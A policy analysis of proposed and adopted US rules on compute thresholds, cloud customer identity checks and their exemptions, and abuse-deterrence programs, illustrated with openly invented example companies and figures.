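It is difficult to choose what a compute threshold should follow. If the November 2026 threshold rose by a factor of 1.6 a year, in line with chip performance, it would reach 30.7 million TPP by late 2028. A customer would still reach the threshold with 86 of the latest chips, so the burden would stay about the same. But 30.7 million TPP is almost the capacity of the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3, and better methods would let a company do more with it than DeepSeek did. A formula that keeps the burden constant would undermine the rule's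 purpose, because BIS is worried about how much computing Chinese companies can use, and that amount doesn't shrink when Nvidia releases a better chip.

Some formulas use a ratio. BIS (2026) eased its license review for certain older chips sold to China, but capped those shipments at 50 percent of the product's shipments within the United States. The cap rises and falls with US shipments, so BIS doesn't have to revise it. However, an exporter needs current sales figures to apply it, and a small cloud provider would not have them as a chip manufacturer does.

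The last method is to rank users and cover only the largest. Kumar and Manning studied a similar method, a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number covered by a fixed threshold would grow rapidly. Ranking is the most accurate way to follow the leaders, but it is also the least predictable, because a company's duties depend on how much computing its competitors use, which they keep secret. Financial regulators face a similar problem when they identify the world's most important banks by comparing them with each other. They collect data from a larger group first, publish the list each November and apply the extra requirements more than a year later, by which time a training run could be over.

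For a duty on cloud providers, the best compromise is probably a fixed number with a scheduled annual review and several months' notice of any change. Providers have to program the threshold into their billing systems and explain it to customers, so they need to know it in advance. Ranking works better for a regulator's own surveys, like the one BIS sent to selected companies in January 2024, because the regulator can choose the recipients.

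### When the duty ends

A rule also needs to specify when a company that has crossed the threshold can stop reporting. The September 2024 proposal required seven quarterly affirmations by email, so a company whose last notification was on April 15 would send its final affirmation 21 months later, in January. A new training run above the threshold would start the count again.

Each affirmation covers the next six months as well as the past quarter, so the company has to know its plans before sending one. The email takes minutes, but someone has to check with the people who run the training. In return, BIS would keep track of developers who train a large model only every year or two, and a company could not time its projects to escape attention.

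However, the text has a gap for clusters. It requires notice of "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, but not of continuing to own or operate one. A company that bought a cluster and kept running it could argue that it had no applicable activities, send its seven emails and stop reporting while it still owned the machines. The preamble describes a duty that lasts as long as the company meets the reporting requirements, which may be what BIS intended. Adding "owning or operating" to the list would fix this.

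BIS also didn't provide a faster exit for companies that fall below the threshold because BIS raises it. They would have to send the same seven affirmations as a company that had shut down its cluster, even though BIS had just decided it no longer needed their reports. A drafter could end their reporting duty on the date the threshold changes. A lower exit point would help companies whose capacity moves up and down near the threshold. If the duty began at 10^20 operations per second and ended at 8 × 10^19, a company that took a few racks offline for repairs would know it was still covered.

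## Leaving out small customers, small providers and low-risk uses

An exemption, such as one for American customers, small companies or product-recommendation systems, works only if someone can show that a particular case qualifies. Showing this can offset much of the work the exemption saves. A provider can quickly look up its own revenue, but it may have to question a thousand customers to find the hundred it needs to check.

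### American customers

The January 2024 proposal would have made providers verify only foreign customers. This would probably have saved less work than it seems for a provider with mostly American customers, because the provider would first have had to find out who was American and, according to the preamble, would have collected the same minimum data from everyone.

A customer could also lose the exemption later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that an American's account would need verification if it gained a foreign beneficial owner, or if the customer resold any part of it to a foreign person. Checking once at sign-up therefore wouldn't be enough. BIS also asked whether providers should have to delete data on accounts that only Americans own and use. Deletion would protect those customers' privacy, but a provider that deleted everything could no longer show why it had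 treated an account as American.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which thought providers would end up verifying everyone, suggested a shortcut for products aimed at larger businesses. A provider could treat a customer as American if the customer signed up from a US internet address, had a US billing address, or certified that it was a US person. The coalition pointed to a similar rule on television captions, which lets distributors rely on a programmer's certificate unless they know, or should know, that it is false.

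The same filing says that attackers can use common services to hide their location, which would defeat the first test. Requiring all three signals would be harder to evade, but it would also catch Americans who are traveling or have a foreign billing address.

For example, Northline Cloud gets 1,000 sign-ups from 900 Americans, 95 honest foreigners and five foreign hackers. Sixty of the Americans lack at least one of the three signals, and ten of the honest foreigners have at least one. All five hackers connect through American servers, and two of them also use stolen American payment cards and lie about their nationality. Each check takes 20 minutes.

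| Who Northline checks | Checks | Staff hours | Hackers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 333 | 5 of 5 |
| Anyone missing at least one American signal | 158 | 53 | 3 of 5 |
| Anyone with no American signal | 85 | 28 | 0 of 5 |

The figures are invented, and a hacker with a good forgery may still pass the check. But the second option saves 84 percent of the work and still checks most of the hackers, while the coalition's version saves only another 25 hours and checks none of them. Prosecutors could at least charge whoever gave a false certificate, if they could identify that person.

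### Cheap accounts and free trials

The coalition also proposed exempting "mass-market" products from the identity checks, meaning those designed for, marketed to and priced for individuals and small or medium-sized businesses. To qualify, the provider would need a policy or contract term that let it suspend customers it had reason to suspect of illegal use. It could use its price list to prove that the exemption applied, and most of its customers would not have their identities checked.

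Most hackers would too, because they favor cheap servers that they can abandon. For the remaining products, the coalition wanted to let providers accept a foreign individual's own statement of identity unless they had specific reasons to doubt it. For a foreign company, a provider would have to ask about beneficial owners at least twice around sign-up and again each year, even if it never got an answer. A provider could follow all of these proposals and never verify anyone's identity. This fits the coalition's view that identity checks don't work, but the proposals don't help a drafter who thinks they do.

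A better argument for exempting cheap accounts is that the checks can harm people who have done nothing wrong. The coalition notes that people living under repressive governments use some of these services to protect their privacy. Nearly all of these people are foreign, so the checks would apply to them, and a provider might have to turn away anyone it couldn't verify.

BIS included free trials in its proposal. Exempting them outright would be hard to defend because trial accounts are the easiest to discard, but a rule could limit what customers can do before they are verified. BIS asked whether to allow access before verification, and its proposal already required providers to set terms for access while a check was pending. A rule could, for example, allow two weeks on a small server with no AI chips, no outgoing email and a cap on connections to other machines. That would be enough for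 a student learning to program but much less useful to a hacker.

Cloud companies already restrict trials to limit fraud. Google, for example, has not let free-trial customers attach graphics chips to their servers. A provider can prove that it applies such limits by showing its settings, without asking customers for information. The limits don't prevent every abuse, because even a very small server can host a fake login page.

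### Services that give customers little control

A rule can also leave out a whole type of service. BIS excluded domain name registration because a company that registers a web address doesn't provide computing resources. It included domain name resolution, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use. The coalition objected that registrars often do both, so they might not benefit from the exclusion.

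It suggested two narrower definitions. One would limit "software" to programs that can harm other systems. This would be hard to apply, because a customer who can run any program can run a harmful one. The other would exclude services whose customers only choose from ready-made templates and functions, such as most blogging platforms. This is more practical, because a provider knows its own product and doesn't have to learn anything about its customers.

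The coalition would also exclude proxy services, which pass on a user's traffic under a different internet address. This exclusion fits the definition because proxy customers can't run their own software, but it doesn't serve the rule's purpose well, since hackers use proxies to hide their location. Other commenters wanted wider coverage. According to the coalition, the Motion Picture Association argued that web hosting and domain registration should count as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Film studios have their own reasons for wanting to know who runs a website, and drafters can expect similar requests from other industries that have little interest in hackers or AI.

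### Why BIS rejected an exemption for small providers

The Regulatory Flexibility Act required BIS to describe alternatives that would cost small businesses less. BIS discussed two besides its own proposal. One was to take no action, which it couldn't do because both executive orders required it to propose a rule. The other was to exclude small entities, which it rejected because giving them unregulated access to IaaS could "allow malicious actors to perpetrate attacks on the entire network".

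This reasoning is odd because it is about customers' access to IaaS, when the question was whether to exempt small providers. A sounder version is that a hacker who rents a server from a small provider can attack the same targets as one who rents from Amazon.

The exclusion that BIS rejected would have exempted every firm with 500 or fewer employees, leaving only 46 of the 1,837 firms in BIS's upper estimate covered. BIS did not discuss a lower limit, such as ten employees. The Act also lists options short of a full exemption, including simpler requirements, later deadlines for small firms, and standards that specify a result instead of a method.

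Under the approach BIS chose, each provider would design its own Customer Identification Program (CIP), and the standards would take account of its size, complexity and risk. That risk depends on the services it sells, how customers open accounts, what identifying information it has and who its customers are. A company that hosts small websites might therefore accept a confirmed telephone number and a matching payment card, while one that rents out large clusters might examine company documents.

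Scaling the program lets a small provider use cheaper methods but not skip any steps. Birchfield Hosting, the fictional eight-person reseller, would still have to collect all the required data, verify every foreign customer, keep the records and certify its program each year. The coalition complained that the proposal listed risk factors without explaining how to weigh them or how much checking was enough. Firms afraid of penalties would then choose the most cautious method. This is worst for a company like Birchfield, which has no compliance staff to judge what it can safely leave out.

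A model program would help small providers more than a general promise of flexibility. BIS could publish one for a host with a few hundred low-risk customers and state that following it is enough to comply. BIS asked whether existing best practices could serve as a model, and whether small resellers would have more trouble developing a program.

### Deciding which companies are small

California and New York have both used a company's finances to decide which AI developers have the heaviest duties. Their laws don't cover cloud providers, but the same tests could apply to them.

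California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has two tiers. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information when it releases the model and must report serious safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it must also publish a detailed safety framework and send summaries of its risk assessments to the state.

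New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different test. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on the computing used to train their largest models, and exempted universities doing academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing with legislators to replace the spending test with California's revenue test. The law is due to take effect in January 2027. The two states' rules still differ in other ways. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

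The two tests can give opposite results, as these invented companies show. Each has trained a model above 10^26 operations.

| Company | Revenue last year, with affiliates | Training compute | Large by revenue? | Large by spending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no product | $0 | $400 million | No | Yes |
| Retail group | $20 billion | $80 million | Yes | No |
| Established AI company | $2 billion | $1 billion | Yes | Yes |

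Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by the following April without releasing a product. A test based on spending rather than revenue would cover such a company once it trained a large enough model. But spending is harder to audit than revenue, which is already in a company's accounts. It is especially hard to audit if the developer owns its chips or pays for them with shares.

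California's two tiers make the error less serious, because a start-up with no revenue still has to report incidents. The revenue test only determines what else it has to do.

Revenue alone would be a worse guide for cloud providers, because a new data center company can install thousands of chips before it earns any revenue. A drafter who wants to exempt small providers could require both low revenue and low total capacity. The test should also include affiliates, as California's does, so that a large provider can't qualify by moving its cheapest servers into a small subsidiary.

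### Would hackers move to exempt hosts?

Exempting the smallest hosts would leave out few accounts, since four companies dominate the market. Small hosts would also gain the most from an exemption, because most of the rule's cost to a firm like Birchfield is fixed, however many customers it has. An exempt reseller's supplier can still cut off servers used to attack people.

However, a provider with a small market share can still host a large share of the abuse. McColo was a little-known hosting company in San Jose, California, whose customers included the operators of several large networks of hijacked computers. When its internet suppliers disconnected it in November 2008, spam worldwide fell by more than half almost overnight. The volume recovered over the following months as the spammers found other hosts.

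McColo shows that exempting a single small company could matter a great deal. But its suppliers stopped the spam without knowing who the customers were, and a host that tolerates criminals probably wouldn't check their identities carefully anyway. The stronger worry is that hackers could move to honest exempt hosts, which would be easy to find because they wouldn't ask for identification. If exempt hosts started with 2 percent of the hackers and a fifth of the others moved to them, their share would rise to about 22 percent. These hosts would then have to deal with the complaints, and other networks might start blocking their traffic.

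Nobody knows how many hackers would move to exempt hosts, because the rule never took effect. A reasonable compromise would keep the identity checks for small hosts but excuse them from updating and certifying their programs every year. That would remove most of Birchfield's yearly cost on BIS's low assumptions and give hackers no reason to prefer Birchfield over a larger host.

### Recommender systems

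The November 2026 license rule has an exemption based on what customers do with the chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the license requirement for data centers that serve companies of concern does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show each person. These systems can use a great deal of compute, so without the exemption a data center might need a license to run one for a Chinese retailer.

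BIS's reason is that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. This is convincing for a system that recommends shoes, but less so for one that recommends social media posts. The same rule lists "weaponized disinformation" among the possible military and intelligence uses of advanced AI, and a recommender system determines how many people see a piece of disinformation.

It is hard to prove that the carve-out applies, because an operator usually can't see what its chips are computing. Some recommender systems also now work much like language models, including those with up to 1.5 trillion parameters that researchers at Meta described in 2024. A customer can also use the same chips to recommend videos during the day and train a chatbot at night.

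Any exemption of this kind needs a method for counting mixed use. If a Chinese customer rents 1,000 H100s and uses 600 of them for recommendations, its total capacity is about 15.8 million TPP, above the rule's 12 million threshold. If the 600 chips don't count, the remaining 400 come to 6.3 million and the data center doesn't need a license. Excluding those chips fits BIS's reasoning better, but it gives the customer a reason to exaggerate how many chips it uses for recommendations.

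Operators will probably ask customers to certify what they are doing. In 2024, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition requested a safe harbor based on such certifications for the reports on AI training. It argued that providers can't monitor their customers' software and lack staff who could interpret it. A certificate is weaker protection under export law, because "knowledge" can include willful avoidance of the facts. An operator would have to take notice if a supposed recommender system ran at full power for six weeks with hardly any user traffic. Even that might have an innocent explanation, since companies sometimes retrain these systems from scratch.

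### Small orders of chips

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 exempted small quantities of advanced chips through License Exception Low Processing Performance. A buyer outside China and other arms-embargoed countries could receive chips with up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) in a calendar year without a license. Before shipping, the exporter had to get the buyer to certify that the order would not put the buyer over the limit.

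The limit was equal to about 1,700 H100s, or 192 of Nvidia's 2026 chips. The Biden White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were smaller than this, particularly those from universities and medical institutions. The exception would therefore have spared nearly every buyer, but most chips would still have needed a license because they go to a few very large buyers.

But 1,700 H100s is a lot for a small customer, more than four fifths of the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. A buyer could also have ordered 1,700 in December and another 1,700 in January, because the limit restarted with the calendar year. Exporters know only what they have sold themselves, so they would have depended on the buyer's word about purchases from other sellers.

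BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so there is no evidence of how well this would have worked. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed several of the earlier rule's license exceptions, and mentions only one that BIS kept, for chip manufacturing. A small buyer therefore cannot assume that the low-volume exception is available.

### Companies with American headquarters

The loss of that exception matters most in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The November 2026 rule requires a license for advanced chips going to these countries because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass them on. It excludes chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, as long as the exporter or other party making the transfer reports the transaction.

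This carve-out is based on nationality, regardless of size. An American cloud company could receive 50,000 chips in Malaysia with only a report, while a Malaysian hospital that ordered eight would need a license unless another exception applied. BIS has some reason to treat them differently, because it can investigate and punish the American parent at home, and a headquarters is fairly easy to document. Still, drafters could have spared small buyers by adding a low-volume exception for local hospitals and universities.

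The exclusion does not cover what the American company does with the chips. The separate license requirement for supplying significant compute to companies of concern applies to data centers "wherever located", so the company needs a license if it rents more than 12 million TPP of its Malaysian chips to Chinese customers. The reports required under the exclusion are about the chips and their buyer, so the company could file them all correctly and still violate the license requirement.

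### A small share of US content

Under the de minimis rule in US export control, a product made abroad is ordinarily exempt if controlled American components account for no more than 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned countries. This threshold does not depend on the size of the customer. There are exceptions, and separate rules cover some foreign products made with American technology.

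If a German company builds a $10 million data center module with $2 million of American chips, the American share is 20 percent, which is below the limit. A $3,000 workstation with a $1,500 American chip has a share of 50 percent, which is above it. A large shipment of chips can therefore be exempt when a single chip is not. The calculation exists to limit American control over foreign products, not to help small buyers.

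The November 2026 rule prevents this. As Morrison Foerster explains, covered American items stay under the rule even after someone builds them into a foreign product. Companies can't rely on the de minimis provisions if they know the data center will use the items in the prohibited way. The German company would need a license to send its module to a data center that it knew would supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. If the data center supplied them with only 5 million, the new requirement wouldn't apply.

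### Time to comply

A transition period delays the requirements for everyone, and the only thing providers might have to prove is when their service began. Under the January 2024 proposal, providers were expected to have about a year to comply after a final rule was published, and they were allowed up to a year to bring their foreign resellers into compliance.

Providers would need much of that time for existing customers, because the preamble applies data collection to them as well as to new customers. If Northline had 10,000 foreign accounts and spent 20 minutes on each, the work would take about 3,300 hours. Two full-time employees could finish it in less than a year, but a 90-day deadline would require six or seven.

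BIS proposed giving every provider one year to comply. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked for longer. One member estimated that a smaller company could need at least a year just to build the system, which would leave no time to use it before the deadline. BIS could have started with the largest providers, which have most of the accounts, and given small ones two years. Hackers might have moved to small hosts, but only until the second deadline.

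The November 2026 rule is much less generous. Data centers that were already supplying significant compute to companies of concern have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Services that began after publication don't get this grace period. Certain shipments already on their way get a 30-day allowance.

The data center must have the license within the 90 days, not just have applied for it. BIS's regulations give the government up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and officials can pause that period while they wait for more information. A data center that applied in the second week could therefore miss the deadline through no fault of its own. A fairer rule would let existing services continue while a timely application is pending, perhaps with a ban on adding capacity.

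BIS has a reason to keep the period short, since the customers can keep using the chips until it ends. A customer with capacity at the 12 million TPP threshold could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days at 16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed, or roughly 70 percent of the computing that DeepSeek used to train V3.

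## Exempting providers that run an approved abuse-deterrence program

Under the January 2024 proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could exempt a provider from the identity checks, even a large one with customers worldwide, if it ran an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program (ADP). An ADP is a set of procedures for detecting and stopping misuse of the provider's servers.

Commerce has apparently never granted an ADP exemption, because the proposed requirements never became a final rule. The evidence consists of the proposed text (section 7.306), the comments on it, and the record of similar programs elsewhere.

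### What the program must contain

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) built the ADP around "Red Flags", which are patterns, practices or specific activities that may indicate an attack. A provider would need reasonable policies and procedures to:

- choose the red flags that matter for its accounts, based on how customers open and use them and on past incidents;
- detect those red flags, where feasible by pooling data with other providers in ways that protect privacy;
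- respond to them, for example by contacting the customer, suspending the account or telling the police;
- update the program as attackers' methods and its own business change;
- keep senior managers involved, train staff and supervise resellers.

The provider's board, one of its committees or a designated senior manager would have to approve the first written version of the program. The three kinds of red flags suggested in the text are suspicious identity information, unusual account activity, and warnings from customers, police or victims of identity theft.

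Much of this comes almost word for word from the Red Flags Rule, a set of US regulations from 2007 that makes banks and other lenders guard against identity theft. That explains some odd entries, such as the suggestion to reopen the account under a new number, which helps someone whose bank details a thief has copied but does nothing about a hacker who rents a server. BIS added government approval, which banks don't need for their programs, and gave little detail about what would earn it.

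An abuse-deterrence program must suit the provider's size, complexity and products. The proposed rule sets no maximum response time and no minimum period for keeping activity logs. BIS asked commenters whether there were security best practices, such as better event logging, that it could refer to in future exemptions. It therefore proposed the exemption before it had settled on a standard.

### Which duties the exemption lifts

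An exempt provider would not have to run a Customer Identification Program (CIP) or certify one each year. Section 7.306 is less clear about whether Commerce could still inspect the provider, because it describes the exemption in three ways. Paragraph (b) exempts the provider from the CIP and certification duties. Paragraph (e) also exempts it from the section on compliance assessments, which lets Commerce demand documents, recommend changes and request an audit. Paragraph (a) would let the Secretary exempt it from everything in the subpart except the reports on AI training and the penalties. Under paragraph (e), Commerce might know little about an exempt provider beyond what the provider put in its annual notice.

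Reports on large AI training runs remain in all three versions. An exempt provider would still have 15 days to report a foreign customer's run after learning of it. This makes sense, because an ADP looks for signs of hacking, and a customer training a large model may show none. (The presidential order behind these reports no longer exists, so a revived proposal might drop them.)

A provider's exemption doesn't extend to its foreign resellers. Commerce would have to make a separate finding for each one. A reseller has to apply through its US provider, according to *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

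Section 7.306 also allows exemptions for a type of account, such as free trials, but its application procedure covers only providers and resellers. To grant such an exemption, the Secretary would have to find that the account "implements security best practices", a requirement that makes more sense for a provider than for an account.

### One provider's application

Suppose Northline Cloud is a mid-sized American company with 200 employees, 10,000 foreign accounts and 3,000 new ones each year. Four employees already deal with abuse, and to apply for the exemption they first have to write down what they do. They look into any new account that starts 50 servers in its first hour, any payment card that appears on several accounts, and any complaint from another network. Northline's board approves the document, and the company sends it to Commerce electronically, along with a separate description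 of its Lisbon reseller's program.

Commerce may then ask for more information. Before deciding, the Secretary has to consult the heads of the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the country's top intelligence official, or people they designate. The text gives none of them a veto. The Secretary weighs five factors:

- whether the program's size and complexity fit the provider's products;
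- whether the program can deter, detect and respond to red flags well enough;
- whether the provider supervises its resellers effectively;
- how far the provider cooperates with law enforcement by supplying forensic evidence;
- whether it joins other providers and the government in sharing and analyzing data.

Northline does well on the first three factors. The FBI has never asked it for evidence, so it has little to show for the fourth. For the fifth, the text describes a consortium that would lend tools and expertise to smaller providers, but not who would set it up or pay for it. The factors have no weights, so Northline can't tell whether doing well on three of the five is enough.

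Northline also doesn't know how long a decision will take, and nothing in the text suspends the CIP duties in the meantime. If the compliance date arrives first, Northline has to write a CIP and start checking its 10,000 existing foreign customers. At BIS's figure of $39 a check, the checks would cost about $390,000.

If Commerce approves the application, Northline must keep the program up to date, send a notice every year and report significant changes. Its statements to Commerce remain in effect until it corrects them, so an outdated description could become a false statement and lead to a fine. Commerce can also revoke the exemption at any time. Northline would then need a CIP, and the text includes no grace period for preparing one, although BIS expected to give providers about a year when the rule first took effect.

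| Step | Fixed by the text | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the program | Five elements; approval by the board or a senior manager | How well it has to detect abuse; response times; logs |
| Applying | Written electronic submission by the US provider | What evidence to include; whether CIP duties apply during the wait |
| Decision | Five factors; consultation with four officials | Deadline; weight of each factor; standard of proof; reasons for a refusal |
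| Keeping the exemption | Annual notice; updates; notice of major changes | Which changes are "significant" |
| Losing it | Revocation at any time | Grounds; warning; time to start identity checks; appeal |

The proposal is much more precise elsewhere. Providers have ten days to give Commerce a copy of a CIP when it asks for one. A company facing a fine has 30 days to object, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. A provider that Commerce refused to exempt would have no similar way to object. It could probably sue under general administrative law, but courts tend to defer to the government on national security, and the compliance date could easily pass before the case ended.

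### Checking papers or watching conduct

The main argument for the exemption is that identity documents can be forged or stolen, and that a provider learns more from what customers do. SIIA wrote that sophisticated hackers rarely open accounts in their own names, and that false identities could make attacks harder to investigate. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition quoted the presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which warned that the identity-fraud market would expand to meet hackers' demand.

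A hacker can also take over the account of a customer who has passed every check. Google reported in November 2021 that attackers had used 86 percent of 50 recently compromised systems on its cloud to mine cryptocurrency. These systems belonged to real customers, many of whom had weak passwords or none. Checking those customers' identities would not have helped, but monitoring might have, because a payroll server that suddenly runs at full power all night is suspicious whoever owns it. Monitoring can also catch American hackers and foreigners who pose as Americans, while under the CIP providers would verify only customers they recognized as foreign.

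However, monitoring works only after misuse has begun. Google reported that in more than half of the mining cases, the attackers downloaded their software within 22 seconds of breaking in. Some misuse also looks normal. A spy copying stolen files to a rented server may look like a company making backups.

Monitoring will also flag some honest customers. If Northline's system wrongly flagged 1 percent of its 10,000 foreign accounts each month, and each took half an hour to clear, staff would spend 600 hours a year on false alarms. Checking the identities of 3,000 new customers would take about 1,000 hours. On these invented figures, monitoring takes less staff time and inconveniences at most 1,200 honest customers a year instead of nearly 3,000. If the system wrongly flagged 2 percent, however, monitoring would take more staff time than the identity checks.

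A more serious problem arises after an attack. One stated purpose of the proposal was to help law enforcement get identity records, which an exempt provider wouldn't have to keep. Investigators might learn from its server logs what an attacker did but not who the attacker was. Monitoring is probably better for stopping misuse, but identity records are better for tracing it if the identities are real. How much the government would lose by granting an exemption depends on how often they are real, which nobody seems to have measured well.

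Some commenters on the 2021 notice opposed any exemptions because they thought exemptions would defeat the purpose of President Trump's order. This is a weak reading of the order, which itself allows exemptions for providers that follow good security practice. The objection is stronger as a practical worry, because hackers could move to exempt providers, as they could to exempt small hosts. They would then face only the provider's monitoring, so approving providers too easily could do real damage.

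### Who would find it worth applying

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that an ADP would probably be more burdensome than the CIP it replaced. One of the suggested red flags is suspicious identity information, which a provider can only notice if it collects identity information. This objection is a little overstated, because the text offers the category as an example and a provider could rely on others. But a cautious applicant would include it, and would then have to do much of the work it had hoped to avoid.

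BIS never estimated what an ADP would cost, but its cost estimates for the CIP can be used to work out how much a provider could spend on an ADP and still save money. At $39 a check, Northline would pay about $117,000 a year to verify 3,000 new foreign customers. Updating and certifying the CIP would bring the total to between $123,000 and $160,000. At BIS's wage of $118 an hour for a manager, that would pay for 1,046 to 1,356 hours of work, or roughly half to two thirds of a full-time job. The exemption would therefore save Northline money if its four abuse specialists already do nearly everything an ADP requires, but not if it had to hire another full-time specialist at that wage.

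For Birchfield Hosting, the eight-person reseller, the CIP would cost $10,495 a year on the low assumptions. That would pay for 89 hours of extra work, or less than two hours a week, which is little time to write, run and update a monitoring program. A provider that opened a million foreign accounts a year would save about $39 million on the checks and would already have a large security team. It would also be more likely to have lawyers in Washington and a place in joint projects with the government. The requirement that an ADP suit the provider's size helps small firms somewhat but doesn't remove the large providers' advantage.

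But one coalition member also estimates that a smaller company would spend over $1 million setting up a CIP. If that is right, even an expensive ADP could be worthwhile. The coalition can't easily argue both that a CIP is ruinously expensive and that an ADP is worse, unless it expects an ADP to include most of a CIP.

Its objection about uncertainty is stronger. It complained that Commerce would have "unfettered discretion" to grant, deny and revoke exemptions, so firms would have little reason to invest in qualifying. Suppose Northline had to spend $100,000 on improvements, had an even chance of approval, and would save $123,000 a year if approved. Northline would need to keep the exemption for more than a year and a half to break even on average, and it couldn't count on that because Commerce could revoke the exemption a month after granting it.

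### What industry asked for instead

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked BIS for four changes to the exemption: a timetable for decisions, more detailed standards, a clearer scope, and rules for revocation that include an appeal. The standards would give examples of red flags, acceptable reseller arrangements, and joint projects that would count in a provider's favor, and would explain which products need a more elaborate program. These requests are reasonable and would take the government little effort. Even a long deadline for decisions would help, since a provider could then apply early enough to have an answer before the compliance date.

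The coalition wanted an ADP to cover only a provider's IaaS products, not other services such as email. That would match the rule's purpose. It also wanted one exemption to cover all of a provider's resellers, which is harder to justify. A reseller's customers may all share one account with the provider, so the provider might see an attack without knowing which customer was responsible. It might then have to choose between tolerating the attack and cutting off hundreds of businesses. The exemption would be safer if it covered only resellers that promise to suspend a customer within hours.

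The coalition also proposed safe harbors for the CIP. BIS would publish several model programs, each for a specified level of risk, and treat any provider that followed the right one as compliant. The coalition's suggestions, such as leaving out mass-market products, would have left most hackers unchecked, but the format would work equally well with stricter content.

SIIA proposed a larger change, in which BIS would drop the CIP, work with other agencies and industry to develop best practices for preventing abuse, and require providers to adopt them. SIIA expected this to work better and cost less, partly because companies and agencies hold different information about an attack, but it gave no cost estimate. The plan would also make an optional program compulsory, so Birchfield could no longer choose identity checks if they were cheaper, and investigators would lose the verified records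 altogether.

Both groups relied on the presidential advisory committee's 2023 report. According to the coalition, the committee recommended developing a framework of best practices before considering identity checks. That order makes sense whichever of the two a drafter prefers, because providers can't predict whether they will qualify for an exemption based on best practices until someone has written those practices down.

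### Approval, safe harbor or certificate

A rule can reward good security through a self-executing safe harbor, which protects any firm that meets the rule's conditions without making it apply to the government. Hosting companies already rely on one in US copyright law. It shields them from damages for their customers' infringement if, among other things, they remove material after a valid complaint and have a policy of cutting off repeat offenders, though nobody has to approve that policy in advance.

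The disadvantage is that a firm may not learn it has failed to qualify until someone sues. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Cox Communications, an internet provider, had lost the protection because it hadn't properly carried out its own policy on repeat offenders. A safe harbor for abuse prevention would carry the same risk, though precise conditions would reduce it. A firm can easily check whether it answers complaints within 24 hours and keeps logs for 90 days, but will find it much harder to tell whether its program is "sufficiently robust", the phrase in section 7.306.

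Another alternative is certification, in which an outside body inspects the firm against a published standard. The law on children's online privacy uses a version of this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves private programs, and websites that follow an approved program's rules count as complying with the government's rules. The FTC therefore reviews a few programs instead of thousands of websites. It has 180 days to decide on a new program.

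Certifiers have a reason to be lenient because the companies they inspect pay them. In 2014, TRUSTe, a privacy certifier that ran one of the approved programs for children's sites, settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of companies with its privacy seals. The researcher Benjamin Edelman had found in 2006 that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. This may be because dubious sites had more to gain from a seal, and a host with a bad reputation would have a similar reason to seek an abuse-prevention certificate.

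Certification would also need a new standard. The security certificates that cloud companies commonly hold, such as ISO 27001, mainly cover protecting information from outsiders. A provider could hold one and still fail to notice that one of its own customers was attacking a hospital. The January 2024 proposal raised the idea of outside audits, but only for the CIP.

| | Individual exemption | Self-executing safe harbor | Outside certification |
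|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An agency, case by case | The firm, then a regulator or court if there is a dispute | An approved inspector |
| When the firm knows | After the agency's decision | Sometimes only after a dispute | After each inspection |
| Work for a small firm | An application, and probably a lawyer | Meeting the listed conditions | Regular inspections and fees |
| Main weakness | Delay and unpredictability | Firms may do only what is on the list | Inspectors depend on the firms for income |

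The review workload would also depend on the number of applicants. BIS allowed 20 hours of staff time to review each notification it expected under the January 2024 proposal. If an ADP application took as long, reviewing the 25 providers in BIS's core group would take 500 hours. Reviewing all 1,837 firms in its upper estimate would take almost 37,000 hours, a year's work for about 18 people, not counting time spent by the four other agencies. Individual exemptions are practical for the largest providers, whose systems are unusual enough to need a close look. For hosts like Birchfield, a published list of conditions would be less work for both sides, but Commerce would need to be able to withdraw the protection from a host that attracted a lot of abuse.

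### Pre-approved data centers

The closest tested version of the ADP exemption is export control's validated end-user (VEU) program, which lets American companies ship controlled goods to an approved foreign buyer without a license for each order. It originally covered buyers in China and India. On October 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a version for data centers elsewhere.

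The Data Center VEU covered advanced chips and most other controlled goods that a data center needs. It was available in countries where such chips require a license, except those under a US arms embargo. Applicants had to describe their owners, customers and security, and accept visits by US officials. Once approved, an operator could move the goods within a country only to another of its own approved sites, and it needed separate permission to re-export them to anyone else. BIS promised to review applications against "detailed and verifiable criteria", a firmer commitment than the ADP text makes. The regulations list every approved company, so suppliers can check a buyer's status.

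No data center seems to have won approval under the program's original form, which lasted only 15 weeks. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule replaced it with two authorizations, one for large cloud companies operating in many countries and one for companies operating in a single country. Both combined government approval with certification, because they required security comparable to FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services that outside assessors check. BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no useful record of how the new versions worked either.

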